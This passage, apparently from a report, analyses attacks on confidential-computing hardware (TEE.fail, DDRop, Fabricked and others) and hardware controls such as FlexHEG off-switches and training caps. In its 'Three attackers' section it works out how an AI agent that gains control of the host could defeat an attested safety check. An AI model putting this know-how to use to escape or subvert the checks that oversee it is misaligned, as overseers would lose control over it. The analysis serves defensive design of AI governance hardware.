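It is broadly true, in defense of SEV-SNP and TDX, that the manufacturers fixed these flaws before they became public, that verifiers can reject machines with old firmware, and that an attacker must already control the host. Fabricked, as published, replaces the measurement in an attestation report but leaves the firmware version unchanged, so a safety office that requires a recent version would reject a vulnerable machine even if its measurement looked correct.

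But a verifier has to know which version to demand. The dates for AMD's main server processors show how long that can take:

| Attack | Researchers told AMD | AMD released fixes | Public announcement | Minimum version for verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 24 March 2025 | June and July 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Added to AMD's bulletin on 27 February 2026 |
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | November and December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | In the bulletin from the start |
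| BREAKFAST | 26 September 2025 | November and December 2025 | 12 May 2026 | Removed from the bulletin on 24 September 2026 |

AMD released the fixes to computer makers, who then had to pass them on, so the fixes would have reached many machines later. Zen 4 server chips went on sale in late 2022, so customers relied on some of them for about three years before AMD fixed BREAKFAST.

Keeping a flaw secret until companies have patched it normally protects users, but in confidential computing the cloud provider that needs the patch may also be the attacker. Schlüter and colleagues point out that providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do. A dishonest provider could use the months in between to attack customers who had no reason to demand newer firmware. Telling everyone at once would expose customers of honest providers to intruders, so the delay is probably still the less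 harmful option.

AMD (2026) lists no attestation value that would confirm the fix for BREAKFAST. It removed the values it had listed earlier and didn't explain why. The same firmware packages fix Fabricked, so a verifier that requires the minimum version for Fabricked should exclude most machines unpatched against BREAKFAST. However, each package has several parts, and a dishonest operator might be able to install the new co-processor firmware without the rest.

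A verifier also needs to trust that the version number is genuine. AMD says one of the BREAKFAST flaws could let an attacker run code on the co-processor, which is more serious than what the researchers demonstrated. The verifier could not rely on version numbers either if the chip's underlying secret had leaked, as happened with the older AMD chip that Shen and Qin attacked.

### Three attackers who use only software

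The argument that an attacker must already control the host is reassuring in some cases but irrelevant in others. Suppose the robot arm's speed check runs in a protected virtual machine on the same server as the planner, which is an AI agent.

An agent confined to an ordinary process cannot use any of the AMD attacks, because it cannot change processor settings, send commands to the co-processor or replace firmware. It would do better to look for a bug in how the speed check reads the agent's commands, which it can send repeatedly. The memory leaks in TDX come closest to an exception, because some of them needed only control of a protected virtual machine. An agent with that control could have tried to read the trusted module's memory, but this would not have let it rewrite the speed check.

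An agent is in a much stronger position if it gains control of the host, perhaps through a flaw in the operating system or with an administrator's stolen password. On an unpatched machine, it could then use StackWarp or BREAKFAST immediately. Fabricked is harder because the agent would have to replace the motherboard firmware and restart the server, which staff might notice. Some motherboards also have a separate chip that accepts only firmware signed by the board's maker, which would stop an agent without the maker's key. AMD's design does not rely on such chips.

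A dishonest operator can use all of these attacks. A cloud company that designs its own motherboards can sign any firmware and restart its servers without raising suspicion. It can also delay a patch while telling customers the patch is installed.

| Flaw, on an unpatched machine | AI confined to a process | AI in control of the host | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | No | Yes | Yes |
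| StackWarp | No | Yes, if hyperthreading is on | Yes |
| Fabricked | No | Only if it can replace the motherboard firmware | Yes |
| BREAKFAST | No | Yes | Yes |
| TDX takeover flaw | No | Yes | Yes |
| TDX memory leaks | Only if it runs a protected virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

Patches do the most good against the AI that has taken over a host, provided the people who run the server are honest. They will install the patch, so the AI has to find a flaw that nobody has reported yet. The five flaws found in TDX show that such flaws exist and that AI can help people look for them. A designer who worries about this attacker should therefore keep as little as possible on the shared server. Moving the speed check to a small separate controller, as Governable AI's first assumption requires, would remove the hypervisor that all the AMD attacks depend on.

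Patches do much less against a dishonest operator, because the operator decides when to install them. The customer then depends on attestation, which in turn depends on AMD or Intel publishing the right version numbers in time. Software-only attacks also make large-scale cheating easier, since one administrator could tamper with thousands of servers remotely. An operator can also open a server and attack the hardware directly. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company does not plan fixes for attacks on the memory wiring, because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

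## TEE.fail and DDRop: attacks on the memory bus

A server's memory sits outside its processor, on small boards called modules that plug into the motherboard. Someone who opens the case can fit a device called an interposer between a module and its slot and record or disrupt traffic on the memory bus, the wiring between memory and processor. In October 2025, TEE.fail used an interposer to steal the key behind Intel's attestations. In September 2026, DDRop used one to make servers accept old data as new. Both attacks exploit a compromise that chip makers accepted so that TEEs could protect more memory.

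### The price of a terabyte

Early SGX processors kept a counter for each block of protected memory. The processor increased the counter each time it wrote to the block and used it in the encryption, so the same data was encrypted differently after every write, and an old copy no longer matched the current counter. Most of the counters were stored in ordinary memory, so they needed protection too. The processor protected them with further levels of counters, until the top level was small enough to keep on the chip.

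*TEE.fail*, the account of the October attack by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, gives 512 MB as the most memory that early SGX supported. Servers now protect 1 TB, which is 2,048 times as much. Intel engineers explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2021) that each extra level of counters multiplies the protected memory by eight. Servers would therefore have needed four more levels, because three would have multiplied the memory by only 512, while four would have multiplied it by 4,096. Intel gives the old limit as 256 MB, which would also have required four more levels.

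Each level uses memory and can require another read before the processor uses a piece of data. Intel dropped the counters. Its server chips use AES-XTS, an encryption method that adds only a small delay to each access, and separate hardware and firmware checks are meant to stop the host's software from altering or replaying protected memory. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that someone with access to the wiring could now tamper with memory or replay it, and that the data would stay secret only if that person saw a single snapshot of it in encrypted form and did not watch it change.

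### Equal data looks equal

AES-XTS is deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same result:

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data)

While the key stays the same, equal data at the same address always produces equal ciphertext. The method works on blocks of 16 bytes.

Suppose the robot arm's speed check writes its verdict to the same block after every command. Someone watching the bus might record these ciphertexts, invented and shortened to four characters:

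7c1e, 7c1e, b309, 7c1e

The arm moves only after the third command. The observer concludes that b309 means "approve" and 7c1e means "refuse", and can read every later verdict without knowing the key.

The verdicts are hardly secret, since anyone can watch the arm. The same method also works on the key that signs the commands. A routine for elliptic-curve signatures works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it copies an entry from a table. If it takes two bits at a time, the table has four entries, so only four ciphertexts can appear where the routine puts the copy:

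| Bits | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 00 | e4a2 |
| 01 | 19f0 |
| 10 | 52d8 |
| 11 | b3c7 |

An observer who sees 19f0, b3c7, 19f0, e4a2 knows that the secret number is 01110100. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of this kind and matched the bus traffic against it. In ECDSA the secret number is *k*, and an attacker who learns it can compute the private key. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because it still copies different data for different bits.

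### TEE.fail: forging reports from an up-to-date machine

Chuang and colleagues, based mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, watched a memory bus for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the cheaper setup fits in a briefcase. The attacker also has to control the operating system, to send the right data through the memory module being watched and to pause the TEE at the right moments.

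Some of the same researchers had demonstrated a similar attack, WireTap, weeks earlier on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, it recovered the key that SGX's Quoting Enclave uses to sign reports. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

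TEE.fail targeted a key higher up Intel's certificate chain. Each machine has a Provisioning Certification Key, which an Intel enclave uses to certify the machine's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer, even one without a TEE.

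Researchers had stolen Intel's keys before, using software alone, and Intel had responded with patches and new keys. This time, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. New keys would travel over the same bus, where an attacker could steal them the same way.

The forged reports also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs. An Nvidia report confirms that a genuine GPU is running in protected mode, but doesn't tie that GPU to a particular virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, one for hosting programmers' notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, and both passed attestation. The applications relied on dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX, and the researchers say every application built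 on dstack was exposed.

The researchers also targeted BuilderNet, whose members assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. BuilderNet uses TDX to keep members from exploiting the pending transactions they handle. A dishonest member with a stolen key could read those transactions and trade ahead of them undetected. The researchers got the master key of Secret Network as well, the blockchain that lost the same key to a software attack in 2022. They took it through the network's own enclave without using Intel's key, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have prevented the theft. Goodin reports that they attacked their own copies of these systems, not the live networks.

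AMD's newest server chips, which use Zen 5, block the software version of this attack. Hypervisors could previously read a protected machine's encrypted memory and compare ciphertexts without a device on the bus, but a feature called ciphertext hiding now prevents this. An interposer can still see the encrypted data as it travels to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a constant-time routine inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine on a Zen 5 chip.

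### How old data passes as new

Encryption without counters also doesn't guarantee that data is fresh. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers. If someone stops a new line from being written, the reader finds the old one and has no reason to doubt it.

Take the robot arm's speed limit. A technician raises it to 1,000 millimetres per second for a test in an empty workshop, then lowers it to 100 before people return:

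| Event | Processor sends | Memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set to 1,000 | c51a | c51a |
| Limit set to 100, but the write disappears | 08ee | c51a |
| The check reads the limit | – | c51a |

The processor decrypts c51a correctly and gets 1,000. The check then approves speeds ten times too high, although its code is intact and the attacker never learned the key or the limit.

A cryptographic code that detects altered data would not necessarily reveal the missing write. If the processor stores such a code with each ciphertext, the code for c51a is still correct because c51a has not changed since the processor wrote it. Only a record of which version is the latest, like the counters in early SGX, would show that c51a is out of date.

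Attackers had already exploited the missing protection on DDR4. *BadRAM*, by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, showed that a module altered for about $10 could make two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker could reach protected data through the second address. AMD responded in December 2024 by adding a check for such duplicates, which Intel's chips already had. Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025, got around these checks with a $50 interposer. The device behaves normally during startup and turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch", according to its makers' website, as reported by The Hacker News (2025). DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which made this trick impractical.

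### DDRop: taking over the page tables

The DDRop device makes the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor noticing. It works on DDR5 because it does not need to redirect anything. Its parts cost $159, not counting labour and development. The researchers, at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, say an attacker can install it in minutes and, if they control the host, do the rest through software. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe traffic, and they were easier to notice because they slowed the bus. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

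The attack on TDX concentrates on page tables, which translate the addresses that a virtual machine uses into physical locations in memory. Intel's trusted module keeps these tables encrypted so that the hypervisor cannot edit them. In outline:

1. The attacker leaves suitable encrypted data in the memory that will hold a new page table.
2. The module clears the table by writing empty entries, and the interposer makes that write disappear.
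3. The old data decrypts into entries that the attacker chose.
4. A virtual machine belonging to the attacker can now reach any address in the server's memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time, and they then used it against another customer's virtual machine. Like SEV-SNP, TDX has a debug mode that opens a protected machine's memory to the hypervisor. The attacker's machine uses a different key from the victim's, so it can only scramble the bit that turns this mode on, which gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, as with Fabricked. Once debug mode was on, the researchers copied the victim's memory and put the original control data back, and the victim's attestation looked no different. An attacker could presumably use the same mode to raise the robot arm's speed limit.

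They also forged a measurement. The attacker starts a rogue virtual machine with any software they like. Its control data is encrypted with the rogue machine's own key, so the attacker can write an exact value there instead of relying on chance. The attacker replaces the machine's measurement with that of a trusted program, and Intel's module then signs a report that the trusted program is running.

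### What Intel's stronger mode stops

Some recent Intel server chips have an optional mode called cryptographic integrity. Intel (2026) explains that the processor stores a short code with each 64-byte line of memory and verifies the code when it reads the line:

code = *MAC*(secret, ciphertext, address, owner)

A *MAC* (message authentication code) can't be computed without the secret, and its value also depends on the virtual machine's key. If one virtual machine writes into another's memory, the code will be wrong and the processor will reject the data, which stops the debug-mode attack. Intel says the mode also adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The codes take up memory space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

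Intel's own comparisons show how much protection against physical attacks on memory has come back:

| Protection | Early SGX | Server chips, default mode | Server chips, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detection of tampering | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detection of replay | Yes | No | No |

The forged measurement still works in the stronger mode, because the attacker's machine writes only to its own control data, using its own key. This is the more serious of the two results for a safety check, because a dishonest owner can start a doctored check and give it the approved measurement without breaking into somebody else's approved check. The stronger mode mainly protects customers on a shared server from attacks through one another's virtual machines.

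DDRop affects AMD's SEV-SNP less, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues show that it can interfere with protected machines on AMD, but they report forged attestations only for TDX. Page tables probably explain the difference. AMD leaves them to the hypervisor and relies on a separate ownership table to catch misuse, so an attacker who already controls the page tables gains nothing by corrupting them. But AMD still doesn't check that data read from memory is current, and a speed check that reads an old limit is dangerous even if its attestation is genuine.

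### Is a physical attack a fair test?

Intel and AMD accept the results but say physical attacks are out of scope. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because its memory encryption was never meant to stop them. Intel spokesman Jerry Bryant told Goodin that full protection would mean significant trade-offs in the total cost of owning a server, and that Intel was looking for a better balance. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail and points to the other layers of security in modern data centres. It does sometimes repair flaws it considers out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released updates in December 2025 for a security processor flaw that required physical access to exploit. The flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace.

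The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust whoever runs the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could install a device without breaking in, such as technicians, suppliers who handle the server before delivery, and staff acting on a government's order. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so the attacker may be the machine's owner, who already has physical access. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that the chip makers excluded physical access "when it's the entire point".

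The chip makers did publish the limitation. Intel's 2021 paper lists it in a table, and an August 2020 message in the Linux developers' thread *Document SGX micro architecture and kernel internals* warned that partial memory protection made the technology much less useful on machines outside one's physical control. But the chip makers and their customers have often been less clear in their marketing. Goodin found Nvidia claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". He named several well-known companies that had made confusing, misleading or false statements, and counted more than a dozen other organisations that had done the same. Meta, one of the companies he named, told him that WhatsApp has extra protections to prevent an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD chips it uses.

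Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders. But a network that lets strangers join from home, or a regulator who wants to hold a data centre's owner to a rule, needs the protection against physical attacks that the chip makers gave up.

### Guards, lists and better encryption

A guarded data centre makes it harder to install an interposer, but the customer needs to know that the server is in one, and an attestation report identifies the chip and the code but not the building. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

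*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding the location. According to *Mind the Gap*, which summarises the design, it combines evidence from the chip maker and the data centre operator. The operator vouches for a TPM in or on the server, and the protocol ties that TPM to the TEE. *TEE Anchor* criticises the extra dependence on TPMs, which have had their own flaws, and notes that getting a signed statement from one takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds. *TEE Anchor* also describes a stricter scheme in which several organisations keep a joint register of chips and their locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags to it, and a majority must approve each addition.

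A simpler approach is to keep a list of approved chips. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. This adds about 5 milliseconds. It works even against someone who has stolen a key from their own machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to a chip that isn't on the list. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. After WireTap, Secret Network took this approach, admitting only known machines and suspending new registrations.

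Lists of approved chips exclude unlisted ones quite well, but they are vulnerable if someone attacked a chip before it was listed, perhaps during delivery. *TEE Anchor* suggests that organisations reset a machine's identity data when they install it, which should make any key stolen earlier useless.

Programmers can make the dictionary attack harder by mixing changing data into each block. Goodin describes a proposal from the TEE.fail researchers that pairs every 64 bits of data with a 64-bit counter, so that equal data no longer gives equal ciphertext. This doubles the memory the protected data needs. The counter does not restore freshness, because it is stored in the same memory as the data, and an attacker can replay an old block with its old counter.

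Only new hardware can fully fix the problem. *BadRAM* names two real solutions. One is strong encryption with replay protection, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is putting memory inside the processor's package, which limits the amount of memory. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for hardware fixes.

### When the owner is the attacker

Most of these remedies rely on an organisation to vouch for its own machines. *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers cannot touch the machines and leaves physical security to the organisation. But a safety check may be there to restrain that same organisation. A factory owner might want the robot arm to work faster than the safety office allows, or an AI company might want to run a model without a filter that the law requires. The AI company would be on the list of approved owners, and its chips would be in a real data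 centre, protected by guards it pays.

The fall in the attack's price from $170,000 to $1,000 matters for hobbyists and small blockchain networks, but makes little difference to a company with thousands of GPUs, which could have afforded the attack at the higher price.

Such an owner may not need to forge a report. If the speed check runs on a server chip, the owner can watch the memory bus, recover the key that signs commands for the motor drive, and use it to sign a command for 2 metres per second. Meanwhile, the approved check can keep running and producing genuine attestations.

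Surprise inspections would catch some cheating. DDRop has to be in place whenever it drops a write, so an inspector who pulls out the memory modules at the right time could find it. TEE.fail is harder to catch because the owner can steal a key, remove the device and keep using the key for months. A verifier might notice if the same chip seemed to run hundreds of machines at once, but a single fake machine would not stand out.

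The best defence for a small check is to run it on a microcontroller with its memory on the same chip, which leaves no external memory bus to watch. An attacker would have to open the chip or probe it in some other way, which is usually harder than fitting a board under a memory module. Intel gave up its counters so that customers could protect whole applications, but a speed check needs only a few kilobytes.

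A filter built on a language model does not fit on such a chip. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 GB, about 30 times the memory early SGX could protect. The designer could keep the signing key on a microcontroller and leave the filter on the server. But an owner who can replay the filter's memory might get it to approve a forbidden request, and the microcontroller would then sign the approval. Protecting the filter from its owner would require guards who answer to someone else, or an enclosure that destroys the keys when anyone opens it.

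## FlexHEG and the enclave off-switch: hardware built to enforce rules on AI chips

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a startup that makes enclave software, built a prototype with controls meant to work even if the machine's owner tried to defeat them. It did not use that kind of enclosure. In the prototype, the custodian of a valuable AI model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on a server in the borrower's own building. The custodian wants to keep the model's weights secret, get usage reports it can trust, and have an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

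Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* gives the steps:

1. The custodian supplies a server with an Intel SGX enclave that contains the access rules but no model.
2. The enclave connects to the custodian's own server and attests to its code.
3. The custodian's server verifies the report and sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. Before each query, the enclave contacts the custodian's server to confirm that the user has queries left in an agreed budget.
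5. To switch the model off, the custodian shuts down its own server. The enclave then gets no approvals, and every query fails.

The borrower controls every cable into the machine and could discard a message telling the enclave to stop. If the model instead needs the custodian's approvals to keep running, blocking them stops it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider withholding permission the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The arrangement fails closed, so a crash of the custodian's server also stops an honest borrower's work.

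The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes its prototype as "not necessarily deployable as is". The prototype ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for large models, and it needed protection against certain hardware attacks. Those attacks have looked more serious since WireTap and TEE.fail. With a stolen attestation key, a borrower could pose as the enclave, receive the model and run it without permission.

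### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would lock the AI chip instead of a single model, so the rules would apply to anything the chip's owner runs on it. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others worked out the design in three reports written for ARIA, a British government research agency, and published in June 2025. The original idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author of the first report.

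A small guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. It could read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt them, sign statements about what the chip had done, and block work that broke a rule. The guarantee processor, the AI chip and all the chip's memory would be inside a tamper-proof enclosure, so an attacker would have no exposed memory bus to tap.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the enclosure could detect tampering. A fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and a circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through. Other sensors respond to lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them working when someone unplugs the machine.

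When the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements or decrypt protected data. This protects secrets, but the owner might still have a working AI chip that no guarantee processor controls. To enforce rules, the enclosure must therefore also disable the chip. Charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing designs, could send a destructive surge through it. Another method uses thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, but chip makers would have to design them in from the start. The tamper circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

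AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure because they run hot and break down. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that carries it away may have to pass through the enclosure's wall. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians would not be able to open a sealed enclosure to make repairs, so Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside.

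### Where to put the lock

Petrie and Aarne compare four places for such controls:

| Option | Time to deploy | Cost or requirement | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Soonest, since parts already exist | No new hardware | Can verify use but not enforce rules; weak against an owner with physical access |
| New firmware on existing chips | 2–4 years | The manufacturer's help and signature | A well-timed voltage glitch can make some chips accept unsigned firmware |
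| Added hardware, such as a modified network card | 2–4 years | $10–100 million for research and development | Better inside an enclosure, but easier to separate from the AI chip than built-in hardware |
| Hardware built into the AI chip | 3.7–7.9 years | A redesign by each chip maker | Best |

Building the hardware into chips would take an estimated 1 to 4 years of redesign, and the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace old ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. Even the options that take 2 to 4 years, if begun in 2025, would be ready between 2027 and 2029, and only if integration went smoothly.

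The $10–100 million programme would need at least 50 to 90 person-years, based on estimates for its separate projects. It aims for a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors if someone has opened it but does not disable the chip. That is enough to verify how a company used its chips, but not to stop an owner who decided to break the rules openly.

They favour the network card because large training runs use thousands of GPUs that exchange data through such cards. Data centres can also replace the cards without redesigning the GPU, as Amazon does. However, the card cannot monitor traffic that stays inside a rack, and Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs directly to one another. This gap may not matter much for a cap on very large training runs, because 72 GPUs performing roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each would need about 44 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. But a rule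 about which models may run would need information from inside the rack. The card can read a GPU's memory directly, though a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake the data it reads.

### Capping a training run

Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No single chip does that much work, so each guarantee processor has to track how much computing went into the data it receives. A simple running total would count some operations twice. Say chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips together did only 3,000.

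In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each processor keeps a separate entry for every chip and sends the whole list along with its data. The receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry:

| Event | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | – |
| A sends data to B, which does 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

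The total is the sum of the entries, so A now has the correct figure of 3,000. The guarantee processor blocks the next step if it would take the total past 10<sup>26</sup>. For a million chips, the list is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange.

A developer could try to reset the count by stopping just below the cap and loading the half-trained model into a new run, disguised as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could hash everything that comes in. It would admit the data only if an auditor had confirmed the source, or had seen the same hash at least three months earlier. The delay slows cheating without ruling it out. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

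Someone could also train several models separately, each below the cap, and combine them into one system, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than a single large model. A bigger problem is that better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time and any number chosen today would need changing.

### Who may change the rules

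Updates are also needed to fix flaws. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if *k* of *n* listed parties had signed it, as in Governable AI. Under an international agreement, the signers would be states or groups of states, and the factory would install their public keys in each device. No single government could then loosen the cap or tighten it to hurt a rival.

The choice of *k* determines who has a veto. Blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, so if an update needs five of seven votes, any three voters can block it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto each, and their basic design requires every approver's signature. Requiring every signature protects well against abuse, but it lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be.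 A diplomatic dispute could also delay an urgent security patch. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for minor updates.

An owner who prefers the old rules has no reason to install new ones, so each version of the rules would expire, for example after three months, and the chip would lock until it received a newer one. This requires a clock that the owner cannot reset. The device would also block any return to an older version.

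Because each version expires, any approver could eventually shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next one. A state that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips could do this and keep its own running. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current version when they cannot all agree on the next.

But suppose there are three approvers and any one of them can sign an extension. If all three sign a stricter version, one could secretly extend the old version for its own data centres, so that only its rivals would follow the new rules. Chips could attest to which version they run, but the state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing. Requiring two signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it lets two approvers threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor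 that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

Designers could limit the signers' power with a permanent baseline that allows small clusters, or programs the signers once approved as safe, but nobody could force owners to patch a mistake in that baseline. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) describes hardware that provides security without giving anyone a covert channel for surveillance. His original plan included rules limiting future rules, so that no update could make chips report to a government. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because someone would have to define "back door" precisely enough for firmware to recognise one.

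### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use and opposes compulsory controls that could disable them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs also run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He warned that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, he cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s that would have let officials unlock private calls. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia prefers security software that users control.

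Nvidia was also defending its sales. China's internet regulator had accused it of hiding a back door in the H20, a chip it made for Chinese data centres. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, because if one key could disable every GPU, anyone who stole that key could do the same.

FlexHEG's designers would require several signatures, publish the design for anyone to inspect, and put enforcement only in specialised AI chips. They also offer a version that only signs statements about the chip's use and cannot stop the chip. The owner decides whether to share those statements. These measures work well against a stolen key but less well against a firmware bug, since every device would have the same bug. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state involved in the design could plant a hidden flaw to sabotage a rival's chips.

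Governments could also abuse keys they hold legitimately. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that several major states would have to agree on every rule, and that determined governments can already carry out mass surveillance. They also expect that governments will impose some oversight anyway if they come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that FlexHEG could make this oversight less intrusive. Requiring agreement protects states from one another, but it does much less for citizens if all the governments want the same thing, such as blocking a model that criticises them. A generous baseline would help citizens more, but it would leave more computing outside the rules.

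### Can an enclosure hold out against a state?

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today. They found only four security devices on sale with the highest US rating for physical protection, all made by IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these four, but researchers broke an older IBM device.

They reply that an enclosure only has to make cheating more trouble than it is worth. Someone might need to open only one device to steal a model's weights, but would have to open thousands to escape a training cap, and inspectors, cameras or spies might notice. This argument is persuasive when a state wants to cheat in secret. But a state that openly abandons an agreement could assign thousands of experts to the problem, and a single firmware flaw might let it unlock all its chips at once.

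Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when cheating would pay. They give a state a value of 1 for keeping the agreement, *W* for winning an AI race, and 0 for losing it or for a catastrophe that harms everyone. If *d* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the first cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't, the agreement is stable when

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

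With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56. These numbers are guesses, and most states would surely rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. But enforcement raises *p*, because a state that breaks its own locks can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement limited to verification would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected cheating.

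The lock might also be faulty when it leaves the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose putting international observers in the factories, assigning devices to customers at random, and testing one in every thousand thoroughly. If someone slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

This probability is 63% for 1,000 devices but under 10% for 100. A hundred devices are far too few for a huge training run, but more than enough to steal a model. The test also has to detect the alteration, which can be hard if a state hid a weakness in the approved design.

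Rival blocs could instead each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would run only when the two gave the same output. A bloc could then no longer escape the rules through a back door in its own processor, but it could still stop the chip by making that processor give a different output. None of these measures affects AI chips already sold without the hardware, which governments would have to register and inspect separately.

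### Prototypes, funding and legislation

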